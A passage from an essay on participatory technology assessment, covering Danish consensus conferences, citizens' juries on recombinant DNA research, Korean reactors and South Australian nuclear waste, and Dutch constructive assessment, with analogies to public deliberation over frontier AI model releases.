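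Supporters of the method like to cite these two cases. In both, the decision followed the conference, but the conference may not have caused it. Members of parliament also heard from parties, expert committees, interest groups and voters, many of whom were already uneasy about biotechnology. As Hendriks notes, when several advisers recommend the same thing, it is hard to tell whose advice influenced the decision.

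A 1989 conference on mapping the human genome offers somewhat better evidence, because researchers have linked it to specific legislation. Heierbacher may be describing the same conference when she writes that one panel firmly opposed compulsory blood tests for job applicants. Parliament took up the subject, and in 1992 Denmark banned such tests as a condition of employment, "partly due to the consensus conference". She drew on an interview with a project manager at the board, who had an interest in crediting the conference, but the claim that it was partly responsible is reasonable.

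The main attempt to measure the conferences' influence is Simon Joss's retrospective study of 13 of them, *Danish consensus conferences as a model of participatory technology assessment* (1998). Joss drew on a postal survey of members of the Danish parliament, long interviews with some of them, and a representative opinion poll on whether the public had heard of the conferences. He considered whether the panels' reports had led to laws or guidelines, and whether members had found them useful in party discussions and parliamentary debates.

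According to Guston, Joss traced legislation to the genome conference and found that the conferences had influenced debate within the parties and in parliament. Joss concluded that participation should help elected institutions assess technology, not replace their own assessment. He also thought it more likely to work where civil society (associations and groups outside government) is strong and articulate.

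Heierbacher cites less favourable figures from an unnamed European study, which may well be Joss's. Three-quarters of the members of parliament knew about consensus conferences, and about half of those had attended one. But only 13 per cent of those who knew about the conferences, or about one in ten of all members, thought that they sometimes led to parliamentary discussions, debates or initiatives. This figure is hard to reconcile with an influence on debate, so Heierbacher may have combined two survey questions, one about discussion and one about laws. Such a survey can also only measure influence that politicians remember and are willing to credit to others.

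Later writers disagree about whether the conferences influenced policy. The sociologist Anthony Giddens wrote in 2007 that they had "directly influenced parliamentary decisions". Horst and Irwin (2010), in *Nations at Ease with Radical Knowledge*, quote him but report that they found it very hard to identify recommendations that had gone directly into Danish policy. Hendriks writes that some conferences prompted new or amended laws, while others had little or no direct effect. Her view fits the evidence best. A panel could contribute to a decision when parliament was ready to make one, but the procedure did not ensure that parliament would be ready.

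Timing was a large part of the problem. Heierbacher writes that the board's reports often reached parliament years before it took up a subject or a few months after it had decided. Members seldom came to meetings about the reports and made more use of public hearings with experts, which the board could organise at one or two months' notice when parliament asked. These hearings had no lay panel, but they dealt with a question that members had already decided to ask.

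### How the board lost its public funding

The board's position weakened after Denmark elected a new right-wing government in 2001. In his New Year's speech of 2002, Prime Minister Anders Fogh Rasmussen attacked "so-called experts who think they know best" and promised to close a number of advisory committees. The list, published three weeks later, included the Board of Technology. The board had spent 15 years giving ordinary people a chance to question experts, but the government saw specialists in public debate as experts too. Horst and Irwin explain that the government was appealing to the same Danish distrust of elites that had helped to inspire the conferences.

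The board survived with less money. It held its last consensus conference of that decade in 2005, as part of a larger, externally funded European project, and had no plans for another when Horst and Irwin wrote. It then lost all its public funding in an ordinary budget decision, as OTA had. Since 2012 it has continued as an independent foundation, and Participedia, an online catalogue of public participation, now describes it as one. The foundation can still organise a panel, but it no longer has the board's official position as parliament's adviser.

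### The first American conference

Organisers in other countries found it easier to copy the procedure than the connection with a legislature. Hendriks counted at least 50 conferences in 16 countries by 2005, but found little evidence that those held outside Denmark had changed policy. Universities, museums, foundations and advocacy groups ran many of them, and some panels reported after the government had already decided. Dryzek and Tucker, in *Deliberative innovation to different effect*, compared conferences on genetically modified food in Denmark, France and the United States, and found that what a panel can achieve depends heavily on the country's political system.

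Guston's evaluation of the first American conference shows in detail how a well-run panel can have no effect on policy. The "Citizens' Panel on Telecommunications and the Future of Democracy" met at Tufts University, near Boston, from 2 to 4 April 1997, 18 months after OTA closed. Private organisations, university programmes and public funders provided about $64,000. Richard Sclove, the critic of OTA, was one of the organisers.

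Student volunteers telephoned about 1,000 randomly chosen numbers in the Boston area. The organisers found nine panellists this way and recruited six more through posters and community groups, to make the panel more diverse. The 15 members received $100 a day. They spent two weekends preparing, heard 16 speakers and wrote a four-page statement. The organisers could not afford to keep all the speakers there for the whole event, so the panel could not cross-examine them together. Sclove, in *Telecommunications and the future of democracy*, thought the process worked reasonably well without this step but regretted losing it, because it lets lay people play one expert off against another.

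Seven to nine months later, Guston's graduate students interviewed 37 people, including 14 panellists and nearly all the speakers and steering committee members. Guston wanted to know whether the panel had affected any public decision, policymakers' thinking, the experts and organisers who took part, or ordinary citizens' knowledge.

Nobody could name a law, regulation, budget or other public decision that the panel had changed, and Guston found no sign that it had altered how policymakers thought about telecommunications. The method attracted some interest. One member of the steering committee briefed three government agencies on it, and one briefing prompted inquiries about holding a similar panel on the environment.

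The effects on the participants were clearer. Nine of the 14 panellists said they had learned some or a lot about telecommunications, and all 14 had followed the subject since, but only four felt better able to influence public policy. Of the 20 experts and organisers, only three had learned anything about telecommunications, but 11 had learned something about citizen participation, chiefly that lay people could make reasoned judgements. Guston admits that many of them had hoped to learn this.

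According to Guston, one main reason the panel lacked policy impact is that the organisers had not made it a primary goal. They mainly wanted to see whether such a panel would work. No legislature or agency had commissioned the panel, so it lacked a client that wanted its advice and could act on it. Its closest links to the federal government were an assistant to a local congressman and an official who handled an agency's relations with Congress. The subject was also very broad, and Congress had passed a major telecommunications law the year before. The organisers told the panellists about decisions that were still pending, but the panellists chose to discuss other things.

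Guston's study covers a single panel, so it cannot show which of these causes mattered most. It does show that a panel free to set its own questions may produce a report that no official can use, though it may also raise something the experts have missed. A sponsor could reduce the risk of an unusable report by telling the panel at the start which decision it is advising on, and letting it choose its own questions about that decision.

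All 14 panellists said they would very likely take part again, but some added that they would want a chance to affect policy. Guston accepted the 1997 panel as a demonstration, but wrote that holding more panels without working for an impact would be "a cruel hoax on the participants".

### ECAST and the asteroid mission

A later American network, Expert and Citizen Assessment of Science and Technology (ECAST), made more effort to find a client. Sclove and colleagues at universities, science museums and policy institutes proposed it in 2010. By 2021 it had held 40 deliberations in 18 American cities, with about 2,100 participants. Kaplan and colleagues, who helped to run the network, describe a three-phase method.

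In the first phase, problem framing, groups of 15 to 20 citizens discuss their hopes and concerns with very little briefing. They then receive more information and consider issues that experts have raised. Experts and interest groups review the results at a workshop and help design the main event. The organisers added the citizens' groups after finding their earlier projects had relied too heavily on experts to define the problem.

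The second phase is a one-day deliberation with 80 to 100 people at each site. The organisers look for a diverse group, usually pay each person $100 and try to keep out professionals and campaigners, who already have other ways to be heard. Participants get a briefing pack two weeks before. On the day, they sit at tables of six to eight with a neutral facilitator. For each topic, they watch a short video, discuss it and record group and individual answers with their reasons.

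In the third phase, integration, the organisers analyse the answers and discuss early results with experts and interest groups, who suggest what to examine further. The organisers then report to decision-makers. A whole project takes 18 months to three years.

An ECAST participant has much less power than a member of a Danish panel, because the organisers settle the questions beforehand, participants seldom question experts directly, and a day is too short to master a subject. But ECAST hears from many more people and does not need them to agree.

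The network's best-known project was for the American space agency, NASA. In 2013 NASA asked for ideas on its asteroid programme, and ECAST proposed a citizen deliberation. NASA had to choose between two designs for a mission to bring asteroid material closer to Earth. One would capture a small asteroid whole, and the other would pick up a boulder from a larger one. In 2014, 186 people considered the programme at two sites, and ECAST also ran a deliberation online. NASA's staff helped design the events and answered participants' questions in a moderated video session.

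The participants almost unanimously preferred the boulder option, which would also develop technology for voyages to Mars and for protecting the Earth from asteroids. NASA chose this option in 2015. Kaplan and colleagues report that NASA took the citizens' views into account and that its choice matched them, but also that many technical factors influenced the decision. NASA might well have chosen the same design without consulting citizens. The government cancelled the mission in 2017, before it flew.

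The evidence for a second effect is stronger. At a public event in 2018, a NASA official said that the participants' emphasis on planetary defence had influenced the agency's decision to create an office for it. This is one official's recollection, reported by the people who ran the project. But the official worked for the agency that made the decision, and the 1997 panel's organisers could cite no comparable source. The recollection also concerned something that NASA had not set out to ask about.

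NASA was well placed to use the results because it had to choose between specific options and its own staff had worked on the project. Its managers had asked for the reasons behind people's preferences and used them to answer critics who thought citizens had simply misunderstood the technology. However, the organisers later recognised that NASA's priorities had limited the discussion.

ECAST tried to work more independently in a project on solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight back into space. Harvard scientists planning a field experiment had approached the network about a deliberation on their proposal. The organisers did not want to help a contested project win acceptance, so they got money from a foundation instead, widened the subject to solar geoengineering research in general and let participants answer that it should not go ahead. Kaplan and colleagues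 think this made the work more rigorous and legitimate, but they could not trace any effect on a decision.

An AI developer that sponsored a panel on its next release would face the same trade-off. It could act on the panel's answer at once, but it would also have a stake in what the panel was asked. An independent sponsor could let citizens say no, but the developer could ignore them. Having a government client would not entirely solve the problem. ECAST had designed and scheduled five deliberations on nuclear waste for the US Department of Energy, but the project was cancelled when a new administration took office.

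### Does the search for consensus hide dissent?

A panel that has to write a joint report has a reason to play down its disagreements. The political theorist Chantal Mouffe objects to the aim of consensus itself, because she sees conflict as an unavoidable part of democratic politics and thinks a declared consensus only hides it. Ulrike Felt and Brian Wynne, who study science and society, raised a more practical objection in a 2007 report for the European Commission. They asked why agreement should help policymakers more than "identifying the central areas where authentic disagreement" remains.

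Horst and Irwin discuss both objections and add that governments often promote public dialogue in the hope of preventing controversy. They cite a 2004 report on nanotechnology in which two British scientific academies recommended debate before "deeply entrenched or polarized positions appear". A sponsor with that hope may treat a consensus as permission to proceed and regard people who still object as a problem to manage.

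The 1997 panel offers a little evidence for the critics. Five of the 14 panellists whom Guston's students interviewed were dissatisfied with the statement they had agreed to. One said it contained "no real solutions", and another said the panel had rushed the ending. These complaints were about vagueness and haste, and nobody mentioned a suppressed minority view. However, people who disagree often use vague wording so that they can all sign the same document.

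Defenders can answer that a panel that needs everyone's agreement cannot outvote a minority. A lone dissenter therefore has some bargaining power, but also faces pressure from a tired group with a deadline.

Horst and Irwin defend the search for consensus on different grounds. They connect it to a Danish ideal that they trace to the nineteenth-century priest and politician N. F. S. Grundtvig. He thought that a people forms its idea of the common good by talking together, and that ordinary people know more than scholars about living together. On this view, aiming for agreement encourages panellists to consider the whole community, and the practice has value even if parliament ignores the report. Horst and Irwin do not claim that it ends conflict, and they warn other countries against using it to do so.

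This account of why the method suited Denmark is persuasive, but it also suggests that the method may work less well elsewhere. A Danish panel could at least claim to speak for a nation with a shared language and history. The release of a frontier model affects people in many countries, and 15 citizens of one country could not claim to speak for the others.

Organisers can also keep the hearings and the discussion without requiring agreement. ECAST records individual answers and reasons, so readers can learn more from the near-unanimity in its NASA project than they would have from a joint statement. Another Danish body, the Council of Ethics, offers evidence that little would be lost by not requiring agreement. Its expert members often disagreed and published their differences, but according to Horst and Irwin, policymakers usually disregarded its recommendations even when the members were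 united. If a panel split ten to five over whether small hospitals should get early access to a model that can find flaws in software, the developer would learn more from both sets of reasons than from a unanimous sentence in favour of fair access.

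## Have citizens' juries ever decided whether a technology goes ahead?

A Danish lay panel wrote its own questions and had to agree on its report, which parliament was often not waiting for. In a citizens' jury, the sponsor sets the question and the jurors can vote, so the format suits a choice between going ahead and stopping. In the three cases where a lay panel came closest to deciding whether a technology went ahead, elected politicians kept the legal power to decide. Two of the governments still followed the panel almost completely, and the third gave up its plan some months after a jury rejected it.

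### How a jury reaches a verdict

Ned Crosby, an American political scientist, devised the citizens' jury in 1971 while writing a dissertation on social ethics. According to the Jefferson Center's *Our History*, he founded the centre in 1974 to refine the method. In Germany, the sociologist Peter Dienel developed the planning cell at about the same time. In each cell, about 25 randomly chosen citizens spend several days hearing experts and discussing the evidence in small groups whose members keep changing. Organisers usually run several cells on the same question and combine the results in one report. If separate cells reach the same answer, it is less likely to result from one persuasive member or a poor facilitator.

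A jury's sponsor, often a government, first sets the question, or "charge". The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Public Participation Guide* describes juries that judge a set of alternatives. The sponsor also sets up an advisory committee to guard against bias. South Australia's Department of the Premier and Cabinet tells organisers to form this committee before they select jurors or witnesses. It works best when it includes people from opposing sides, who can object to a slanted question or a one-sided list of witnesses while there is still time to change it.

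Organisers usually select the jurors in two steps. The Australian foundation newDemocracy explains in *What is a Citizens' Jury?* that it posts invitations to a random sample of addresses, which reaches tenants and people who are not on the electoral roll. It then makes a second random draw from those who say they are available, matching the jury to the population on chosen characteristics. Crosby's centre uses age, education, place of residence, race and political affiliation. The second draw can correct for too many graduates among the volunteers, but it can correct for too many people with strong feelings about the subject only if the organisers ask about those feelings and balance them too.

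The Jefferson Center's *Components of a Citizens Jury* recommends 15 to 24 jurors and three to six days. Some witnesses give background, while others argue for a position, and all must leave plenty of time for questions. Moderators keep the discussion on the jury's assigned task and stop any one juror from dominating it. The staff ask jurors every day whether they are being fair. The jurors then deliberate without the witnesses and write their recommendations in their own words. Unlike criminal jurors, they give reasons and need not be unanimous.

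A jury differs from a consensus conference in two ways that matter for a release decision. First, the sponsor frames the question. This makes a jury less likely to produce a report that no official can use, as the 1997 American panel on telecommunications did, but it also lets the sponsor leave out the question that citizens most want to answer. Second, jurors can vote, so readers can see how many of them disagreed. Juries have since considered questions about AI, such as how far a system should explain its decisions.

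### Genetic research in Cambridge, Massachusetts

The earliest of the three panels worked much like a citizens' jury, but it was not one in Crosby's sense because its members were appointed. The panel considered recombinant DNA research, in which scientists join genetic material from different organisms, usually by inserting it into bacteria.

In 1974 leading molecular biologists agreed to put off some experiments because they were unsure whether the altered organisms might be dangerous. The next year, participants at a conference at Asilomar in California decided that research could resume under rules. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the work, published its guidelines on 23 June 1976. They graded laboratories from P1, the least secure, to P4, and required some experiments to use bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory.

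Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory. According to Scheffler's *Asilomar Goes Underground* (2025), the university advertised the required public meeting in a local newspaper's classifieds, without mentioning recombinant DNA, and few people came. Some Harvard biologists objected to the plan. In June a weekly paper ran a cover story on "Biohazards at Harvard", and Cambridge's mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who had often fought the university, called public hearings.

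On 7 July the city council voted five to four for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments, according to *Current Opinion*, an account from that year by Science for the People, a group of left-wing scientists critical of the research. Some later histories describe a ban on all recombinant DNA work. The earlier account is more specific, and Time's *Doomsday* also describes a pause on P3 research, which Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) agreed to at the council's request.

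The council also asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to set up a Cambridge Experimentation Review Board. He chose residents "from different walks of life" for it. In a letter (City of Cambridge, 1976), he explained that he had decided against a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because the two camps would have tried to win over the neutrals. He also decided against scientists, who were themselves divided over the hazards, because he thought it would be extremely hard to find knowledgeable ones without preconceived views.

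Cramer's *Sullivan Names Nine Residents To Sit On DNA Review Panel* lists a public health nurse, a nun who was secretary to a hospital's board, a structural engineer, an infectious disease doctor and two former city councillors, one of whom had also been mayor. Another member, Sheldon Krimsky, worked on environmental policy at Tufts University. The city's health commissioner was the first chairman. By the time the board reported, it had eight members and the former mayor, Daniel Hayes, was chairman. None of the members was a molecular biologist, but they were better connected and more experienced in public affairs than randomly chosen residents would have been.

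Sullivan asked the board whether P3 research in Cambridge might harm public health in the city. He let it hire consultants, subject to his approval, and ask the universities for laboratory plans and reports from their safety committees. He gave it two months, but it took about five. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* reports that the board heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25. The members thought of themselves as a citizens' court and, according to Scheffler, wanted proof of safety "beyond all reasonable doubt". No scientist could have met that standard if it were taken literally, but in practice the board looked for precautions that would make the remaining risk acceptable.

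In January 1977 the members unanimously recommended that P3 research go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with some additions. According to Dalton's *DNA, Eventually*, the most important addition was that all P3 experiments should use a weakened strain of bacteria that rarely survives outside the laboratory. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist, thought this strict enough for P4 work. Hayes replied that it added caution "at not much trouble to the researcher". Meselson and George Wald, a Harvard biologist who opposed the research, praised the board's work. Their praise is good evidence that the board was fair and understood the subject, though it does not show that the verdict was correct.

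The board could only advise the council, which extended the moratorium by 30 days while it considered the report and voted on 7 February to let the research continue. The Economist's *One city's concern* put the total delay at seven months. Nearly all the recommendations became law. The council's ordinance banned P4 research and created a city committee to oversee the universities' safety committees. According to the National Library of Medicine, the ordinance also required the universities' committees to include representatives of laboratory technicians, and required safety training for workers.

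David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate at MIT, complained that Cambridge's rules forbade experiments that the NIH allowed. The rules also forced some Harvard biologists to borrow laboratory space elsewhere, and their colleague Walter Gilbert did important gene-cloning experiments at Porton Down, a biological warfare laboratory in Britain.

Yet companies later found the rules useful. When the biotechnology firm Biogen looked for an American site in 1980, one of its executives preferred Cambridge partly because the city had already been through its dispute, while neighbouring towns were still uncertain. The Genetics Institute, also a new firm, met fierce opposition in Somerville and Boston, which had no rules, and set up in Cambridge in 1982. Scheffler argues that settled local rules helped the industry grow. The evidence supports this, although both firms also wanted to be close to Harvard and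 MIT.

Leber (2025), in *Eine Kontroverse auf Tape*, thinks historians have made too much of the episode. The board largely accepted the federal guidelines. Harvard never used the new laboratory for P3 experiments, because the NIH had relaxed its rules by the time it was ready. Krimsky later wrote an influential history of the dispute, *Genetic Alchemy*, and reviewers accused him of bias because he had sat on the board. Leber is right that the board did not overturn scientists' judgement, but it did set enforceable conditions that the scientists had not chosen.

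Those conditions did not last. In 1978 the city accidentally repealed the ordinance while passing another, and by the spring of 1979 its oversight committee had lost too many members to function. Nobody seems to have noticed the repeal until Biogen applied for permission to open. The city then negotiated new rules with the company, which accepted inspections and fees but resisted an annual review of its permit. The council passed the new rules in 1981.

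### South Korea's half-built reactors

Moon Jae-in became president of South Korea in May 2017 after promising to halt construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Gori 5 and 6, near Busan. By then the builders had finished more than a quarter of the work. Nuclear Engineering International put the money already spent at 1.6 trillion won ($1.4 billion). Moon's government appointed a committee to organise a public deliberation instead of cancelling the reactors at once. Aju Daily reports that he promised to respect whatever the committee recommended.

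Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power, the state-owned company building the reactors, agreed in July to suspend work for three months. It expected to spend about 100 billion won ($88 million) maintaining the site and equipment during the pause, according to World Nuclear News' *Citizens recommend completion of Korean units*.

The committee carried out four rounds of surveys, which included telephone interviews with 20,006 people. It invited 500 randomly selected citizens to deliberate. Participedia records that 478 came to the first meeting on 16 September and 471 stayed until the final vote. They received a 70-page sourcebook. The committee wrote the chapters on the procedure and on nuclear power in general, and each side wrote one chapter arguing for or against finishing the reactors. The participants then heard experts, held discussions and met for a last session from 13 to 15 October.

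This was a deliberative opinion poll, though English-language newspapers often called it a citizens' jury. Participants learn and discuss together as jurors do, then each fills in a questionnaire, and the organisers report the percentages. Hundreds of people can take part this way, but they do not write a joint explanation of their verdict. The committee said a stable power supply was a main reason for the result, according to VnExpress' *S.Korea survey backs restarting construction of 2 nuclear reactors*.

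On 20 October the committee announced that 59.5 per cent wanted construction to resume and 40.5 per cent wanted it to stop for good. The gap was much larger than the margin of error of about 3.5 points. The committee's head, Kim Ji-hyung, said that support for finishing the reactors had grown during the process and that many people in their twenties and thirties had changed their minds (Jung 2017, *59.5% vs 40.5% for resumption of nuclear project*).

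The vote was not legally binding. Power Magazine reported that the cabinet still had to endorse the recommendation at its next meeting, on 24 October. Moon accepted the recommendation before that meeting and said construction would resume quickly. According to World Nuclear News' *South Korean president accepts public decision*, he also asked people who had supported his election pledge to respect the result.

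Of the three cases, this one offers the best evidence that a lay panel changed whether a project went ahead. The decision went against the president's pledge, so he cannot simply have used the panel to approve what he already wanted. However, setting up a panel at all suggests that he had doubts about cancelling reactors on which the country had already spent so much, and the panel may have given him a way out of the pledge.

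### Foreign nuclear waste in South Australia

In May 2016 a royal commission, an official inquiry set up by South Australia, recommended that the state earn money by storing and disposing of other countries' nuclear waste. Green reports in *South Australian Citizens' Jury rejects nuclear waste dump plan* that the plan was for 138,000 tonnes of high-level waste and 390,000 cubic metres of intermediate-level waste.

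The state government consulted the public in three stages. A jury of 50 first chose the parts of the commission's report that everyone needed to discuss. Officials then held more than 200 public sessions. Finally, a second jury of about 350 people considered under what circumstances, if any, South Australia could "pursue the opportunity" to take the waste. The second jury was far larger than the juries Crosby's centre recommends.

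The second jury met for six days over three weekends in October and November. It heard from more than 100 witnesses, including specialists in safety and economics and Aboriginal representatives, according to World Nuclear News' *Citizens' Jury says no to South Australian waste disposal*. Two-thirds of the jurors rejected the plan "under any circumstances". Their 50-page report raised concerns about the economics, safety, trust and a lack of consent, particularly from Aboriginal people, according to The New Daily's *SA citizen’s jury vote against storing nuclear waste* (2016). Better engineering could have addressed some of the safety concerns, but the plan's supporters could not have gained consent or trust by producing more technical evidence.

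The state's premier, Jay Weatherill, did not treat the verdict as final. He said the government had to consider all the community's views, and then raised the idea of a referendum. Linksunten's *Is South Australia's nuclear dumping plan dead?* quotes a Green member of the state parliament who said the government lacked the upper-house votes to hold one. The leader of the opposition declared the plan dead in the week after the verdict, and some months later Weatherill also called it "dead", according to another article on Linksunten. Both articles are reposts on an activist website and oppose the plan, so they are weak sources for the debate as a whole, but their reports rest on named politicians' public statements.

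The jury had no legal force, and its influence is hard to separate from that of the Liberals, the opposition party. The head of the state's main business lobby credited both: "Between the Liberals and the citizens' jury, the thing is dead." The jury probably made it easier for the Liberals to reject a plan that already divided the public.

### Why the verdicts took effect

In Cambridge and South Korea, work stopped while the panels met. The pause kept the decision open and gave the universities and the reactor company a strong reason to cooperate, since they could not resume until the panel had finished. Without Cambridge's moratorium, Harvard and MIT could have started P3 experiments as soon as they had the laboratories, and the board would have been advising on work already under way. South Australia did not need a pause because nobody had begun to build.

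Specific questions also helped. The Cambridge board had to consider one class of experiment in one city, and the Koreans had to choose between finishing two reactors and abandoning them. A council or cabinet could act on either answer at once. South Australia's question was looser, and if the jury had answered with a list of circumstances, the government would have had to decide whether each had been met. The two-thirds majority avoided this by ruling out every circumstance, but the government could still argue that the other third, and the wider public, had not had their say.

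Moon was the only leader who had promised in advance to follow the panel, and he accepted its answer within days. The Cambridge council had made no such promise, but it had asked for the board and had the legal power to act on its advice. The council was split almost evenly, and a unanimous report gave councillors on both sides something they could vote for. Weatherill had neither promised to follow the jury nor secured the opposition's support, and the plan's future stayed unclear for months.

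Three cases are too few to show which of these conditions mattered most. They also reveal little about whether a panel can stop a project that is already under way, since none of the three did. The Cambridge and Korean panels let powerful institutions continue with work they wanted to do. The South Australian jury rejected a plan, but the government could carry out that verdict by doing nothing. A promise to follow a panel would be harder to keep if the panel told a developer to abandon a finished product.

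### Witnesses, framing and political cover

Whoever chooses the witnesses can influence the verdict. Even a balanced list of witnesses may favour the side with better speakers. Cambridge Day writes that the scientists who supported recombinant DNA research had the "more polished argument", though it adds that the existing data also favoured them. Organisers can reduce this problem by letting each side choose some of the witnesses and write part of the briefing, as the Korean committee did with its sourcebook. Jurors also need to be able to ask for evidence that neither side has offered. The Cambridge board could do this because it had months to work and the right to request documents and hire consultants.

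Giving two sides equal time can mislead jurors when the evidence strongly favors one. An oversight group can ask independent specialists to explain how strong the evidence is, but it then faces Sullivan's difficulty of finding specialists whom both sides trust. Timing may also matter. In the Korean poll, the closing presentations may have influenced the last survey more than arguments people had heard weeks earlier.

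Jury selection can cause similar disputes. World Nuclear News' *Facts alone do not convince South Australians* criticised the South Australian jury as random in name but weighted towards people who had opted in. Green, an anti-nuclear campaigner, accused the government of the opposite bias and called the jury part of an attempt to "manufacture support". The jury rejected the government's plan, which counts against Green's claim, since a successfully steered jury would not usually do that. The complaint about volunteers is harder to dismiss, because organisers cannot force people to serve and opponents of the waste plan may well have been keener to accept the invitation.

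The way a sponsor frames the question can do more damage than a poor witness list, because jurors may never learn what they were not asked. The Cambridge board set aside the "philosophical issues" of genetic engineering as outside its task. The geneticist George Church, who took part in the early research, told The Harvard Crimson that the debate was almost entirely about accidental releases and ignored deliberate misuse, such as bioterrorism. The debate also gave little attention to industrial production, which soon raised new questions about waste and larger volumes of bacteria. Yet if the board had tried to settle all of this in a few months, its report would probably have been vaguer. A sponsor can keep the question narrow and still ask jurors to list what they think it leaves out.

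Governments may also ignore an unwelcome verdict, or use a welcome one to avoid blame. Weatherill came close to ignoring his jury at first, and Moon could tell disappointed supporters that citizens had made the decision. If a government publicly promises beforehand to follow the verdict, it will find the verdict harder to ignore but may also find it easier to avoid blame. The Cambridge council handled this best. Its members debated the board's report and passed a law under their own names, so voters still knew whom to hold responsible.

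### One reactor and many models

All three panels dealt with work at a particular place, under a government with authority over it. Nobody could move the Korean reactors abroad or copy them. Genetic research was more mobile, and Gilbert took his experiments to Britain. A frontier model is more mobile still, because its developer can offer it in many countries over the internet. One country's jury could keep the model from users in that country, but people elsewhere would still be exposed to whatever it helped its other users do. A jury in the developer's country might get the release stopped altogether but, like a consensus conference, it could not claim to speak for people in other countries.

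A pause may achieve less when a developer has rivals. While the Korean panel met, no competitor was about to finish the same reactors, and the builder could estimate the cost of waiting. If an AI company held back a model for three months, a competitor might release one with similar abilities. The company would then lose customers, and the public would face much the same risk as before. A jury that considered only that company's model would therefore achieve little.

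The Cambridge ordinance avoided a smaller version of this problem because it applied to Harvard, MIT and any other laboratory that opened in the city. A government could likewise ask a jury about a kind of capability, such as the ability to find and exploit flaws in widely used software, and apply the answer to every developer it regulates. That would stop domestic developers from undercutting one another, but foreign developers could still undercut them. If the jury rejected the capability, an open-weight release anywhere in the world could still make it available.

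## How does constructive technology assessment change a technology while it is being built?

Constructive technology assessment starts while developers are still choosing what to make. Organisers bring the developers together with people who will use the technology, regulate it or live with its effects, and try to get those people's concerns into the design. The South Korean panel started later, and could recommend finishing two reactors or abandoning them but could not redesign them.

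### Why the Dutch moved assessment into design

In 1984 the Dutch government called for a new kind of technology assessment. Schot (2001), in *Towards New Forms of Participatory Technology Development*, explains that officials had wanted assessors to predict effects, often with complex models, and now also wanted them to help people work out what they needed from new technologies and to supply that information while decisions were still open. In 1986 the government set up the Netherlands Organisation for Technology Assessment (NOTA), which paid for much of the early work on constructive technology assessment.

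Schot and Rip (1997), in *The past and future of constructive technology assessment*, argued that assessors should help broaden the design, development and introduction of a technology instead of studying the impacts of a finished one. They objected to an established division of labour in which some organisations promote technologies and others control them. Under this division, as Schot describes it in an encyclopedia entry, *Constructive Technology Assessment*, designers are free to experiment in the laboratory without thinking about wider effects, and regulators later limit how people may use the results. By then the designers have made assumptions about who the users are, what rules and infrastructure exist, and who is responsible for what. Regulators can restrict the product, but they have a much harder time undoing those assumptions.

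Asking customers what they think does not solve this if the designers have already chosen the questions. Car makers ask drivers who try a new model about its comfort, speed and acceleration, and learn that drivers want more of all three, but they do not ask how else people might like to travel. Early telephone companies sold the telephone as a practical tool and tried to discourage idle chat. They took some time to see that chatting was a large market.

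Schot proposes three criteria for judging whether a project has broadened a design. Participants should anticipate effects regularly, not just at the start. They should recognise that technical choices are also social choices, which he calls reflexivity. Finally, they should learn, and he distinguishes two levels of learning. A food company that finds out what texture customers want has learned at the first level. If it starts to question why people want meat at all, it has reached the second.

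NOTA soon lost interest in constructive assessment. It had recommended that every technology subsidy programme spend at least 1 per cent of its money on assessment, and had run the PRISMA project to get environmental concerns into companies' designs. Some firms changed their designs, but they mostly chose small, easy improvements and did not discuss more radical ones with environmental groups. After an evaluation in 1992, NOTA became the Rathenau Institute and concentrated on public debate and on serving parliament, which could ask for advice and use it. Constructive assessment had no such obvious client. In 1993 the institute held a consensus conference on genetically modified animals, modelled on the Danish ones.

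### Three ways to influence a design

Schot and Rip identify three general strategies, which they call technology forcing, strategic niche management and loci for alignment.

In technology forcing, a government sets a requirement that existing products cannot meet, so developers have to invent something that can. California did this with its Zero-Emission Vehicle programme. The requirement gives car makers, regulators and drivers a reason to respond to one another, so they do not have to meet for this to work. The regulator needs to know what to require, and may have to adjust the requirement as the technology develops. California's Air Resources Board revised its programme in 1996.

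In strategic niche management, developers try out a technology with real users in a protected setting before it has to compete in the open market. Researchers have applied the idea to trials of electric vehicles, which let makers learn how people used the cars while both the cars and the users' habits could still change. A trusted-partner release of an AI model could work similarly if the developer used the trial to revise the model or its conditions of use. A developer that only wanted to delay wider access would learn much less.

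A locus for alignment is a setting where developers and affected groups meet and adjust their plans to one another. Schot describes one from the Dutch Sustainable Technology Programme, which began in 1993. In a project backed by Unilever and others, universities, supermarkets, food companies, ministries, and consumer and environmental organisations met three times to discuss new protein foods that could replace meat. They described how they imagined people using the foods, negotiated over what would make the foods acceptable, and wrote minimum standards.

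The discussions showed that developers had paid too little attention to taste and texture, and this helped to redirect the research. Several firms and universities started research programmes on the options the group had proposed. This is good evidence that outsiders can influence a design early. But the group never discussed why people value the foods they eat, so by Schot's criteria it did not reach the second level of learning. Consumer and environmental groups also had no continuing role in the research that followed.

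Although the programme had adopted constructive assessment as a principle, most of its other projects left users and citizens out altogether. The managers depended on businesses for long-term funding and felt pressed to offer them promising technical options, so they had little reason to put the principle into practice. Many also saw the problems as purely technical.

### Mapping an industry and writing its possible futures

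A meeting like the one on protein foods takes a lot of preparation. *Constructing Productive Engagement* (te Kulve and Rip, 2011) describes how to prepare one, using nanotechnology in food packaging as an example. Companies and researchers hoped to use extremely small particles and structures to keep food fresh, kill microbes or detect spoilage. Environmental groups worried about the release of silver particles, and companies worried about a public backlash.

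The organisers first map the industry by finding out who is developing what, who could block it, what each group expects, and how willing each is to plan with the others. This willingness varies a great deal. Monsanto refused to discuss its genetically modified products with civil society groups, while DuPont worked with the campaign group Environmental Defense on a framework for judging the risks of nanomaterials.

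In food packaging, the map showed a waiting game, with regulators waiting for companies to bring products to market and companies waiting for regulators to clarify the rules before investing. Retailers had the most influence over which products reached shoppers, so a workshop without them would have left out the people most able to change the outcome. Te Kulve and Rip also advise organisers to consider parties with no direct part in developing a technology. Insurers, for instance, can demand changes to it as a condition of covering it.

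From the map, the organisers write socio-technical scenarios. These are short accounts of how a technology and the groups around it might develop together, starting from pressures that already exist. A scenario of this kind is not a forecast. It gives people with different interests something specific to argue about, and they can change it when they think it gets their own behaviour wrong. te Kulve and Rip wrote three:

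- Nobody coordinates. Researchers turn to work that pays off sooner, and the larger promises of nanotechnology in packaging fade.
- Governments regulate. Clear rules reassure shoppers and retailers, but the cost of compliance falls hardest on small firms, so large companies gain an advantage.
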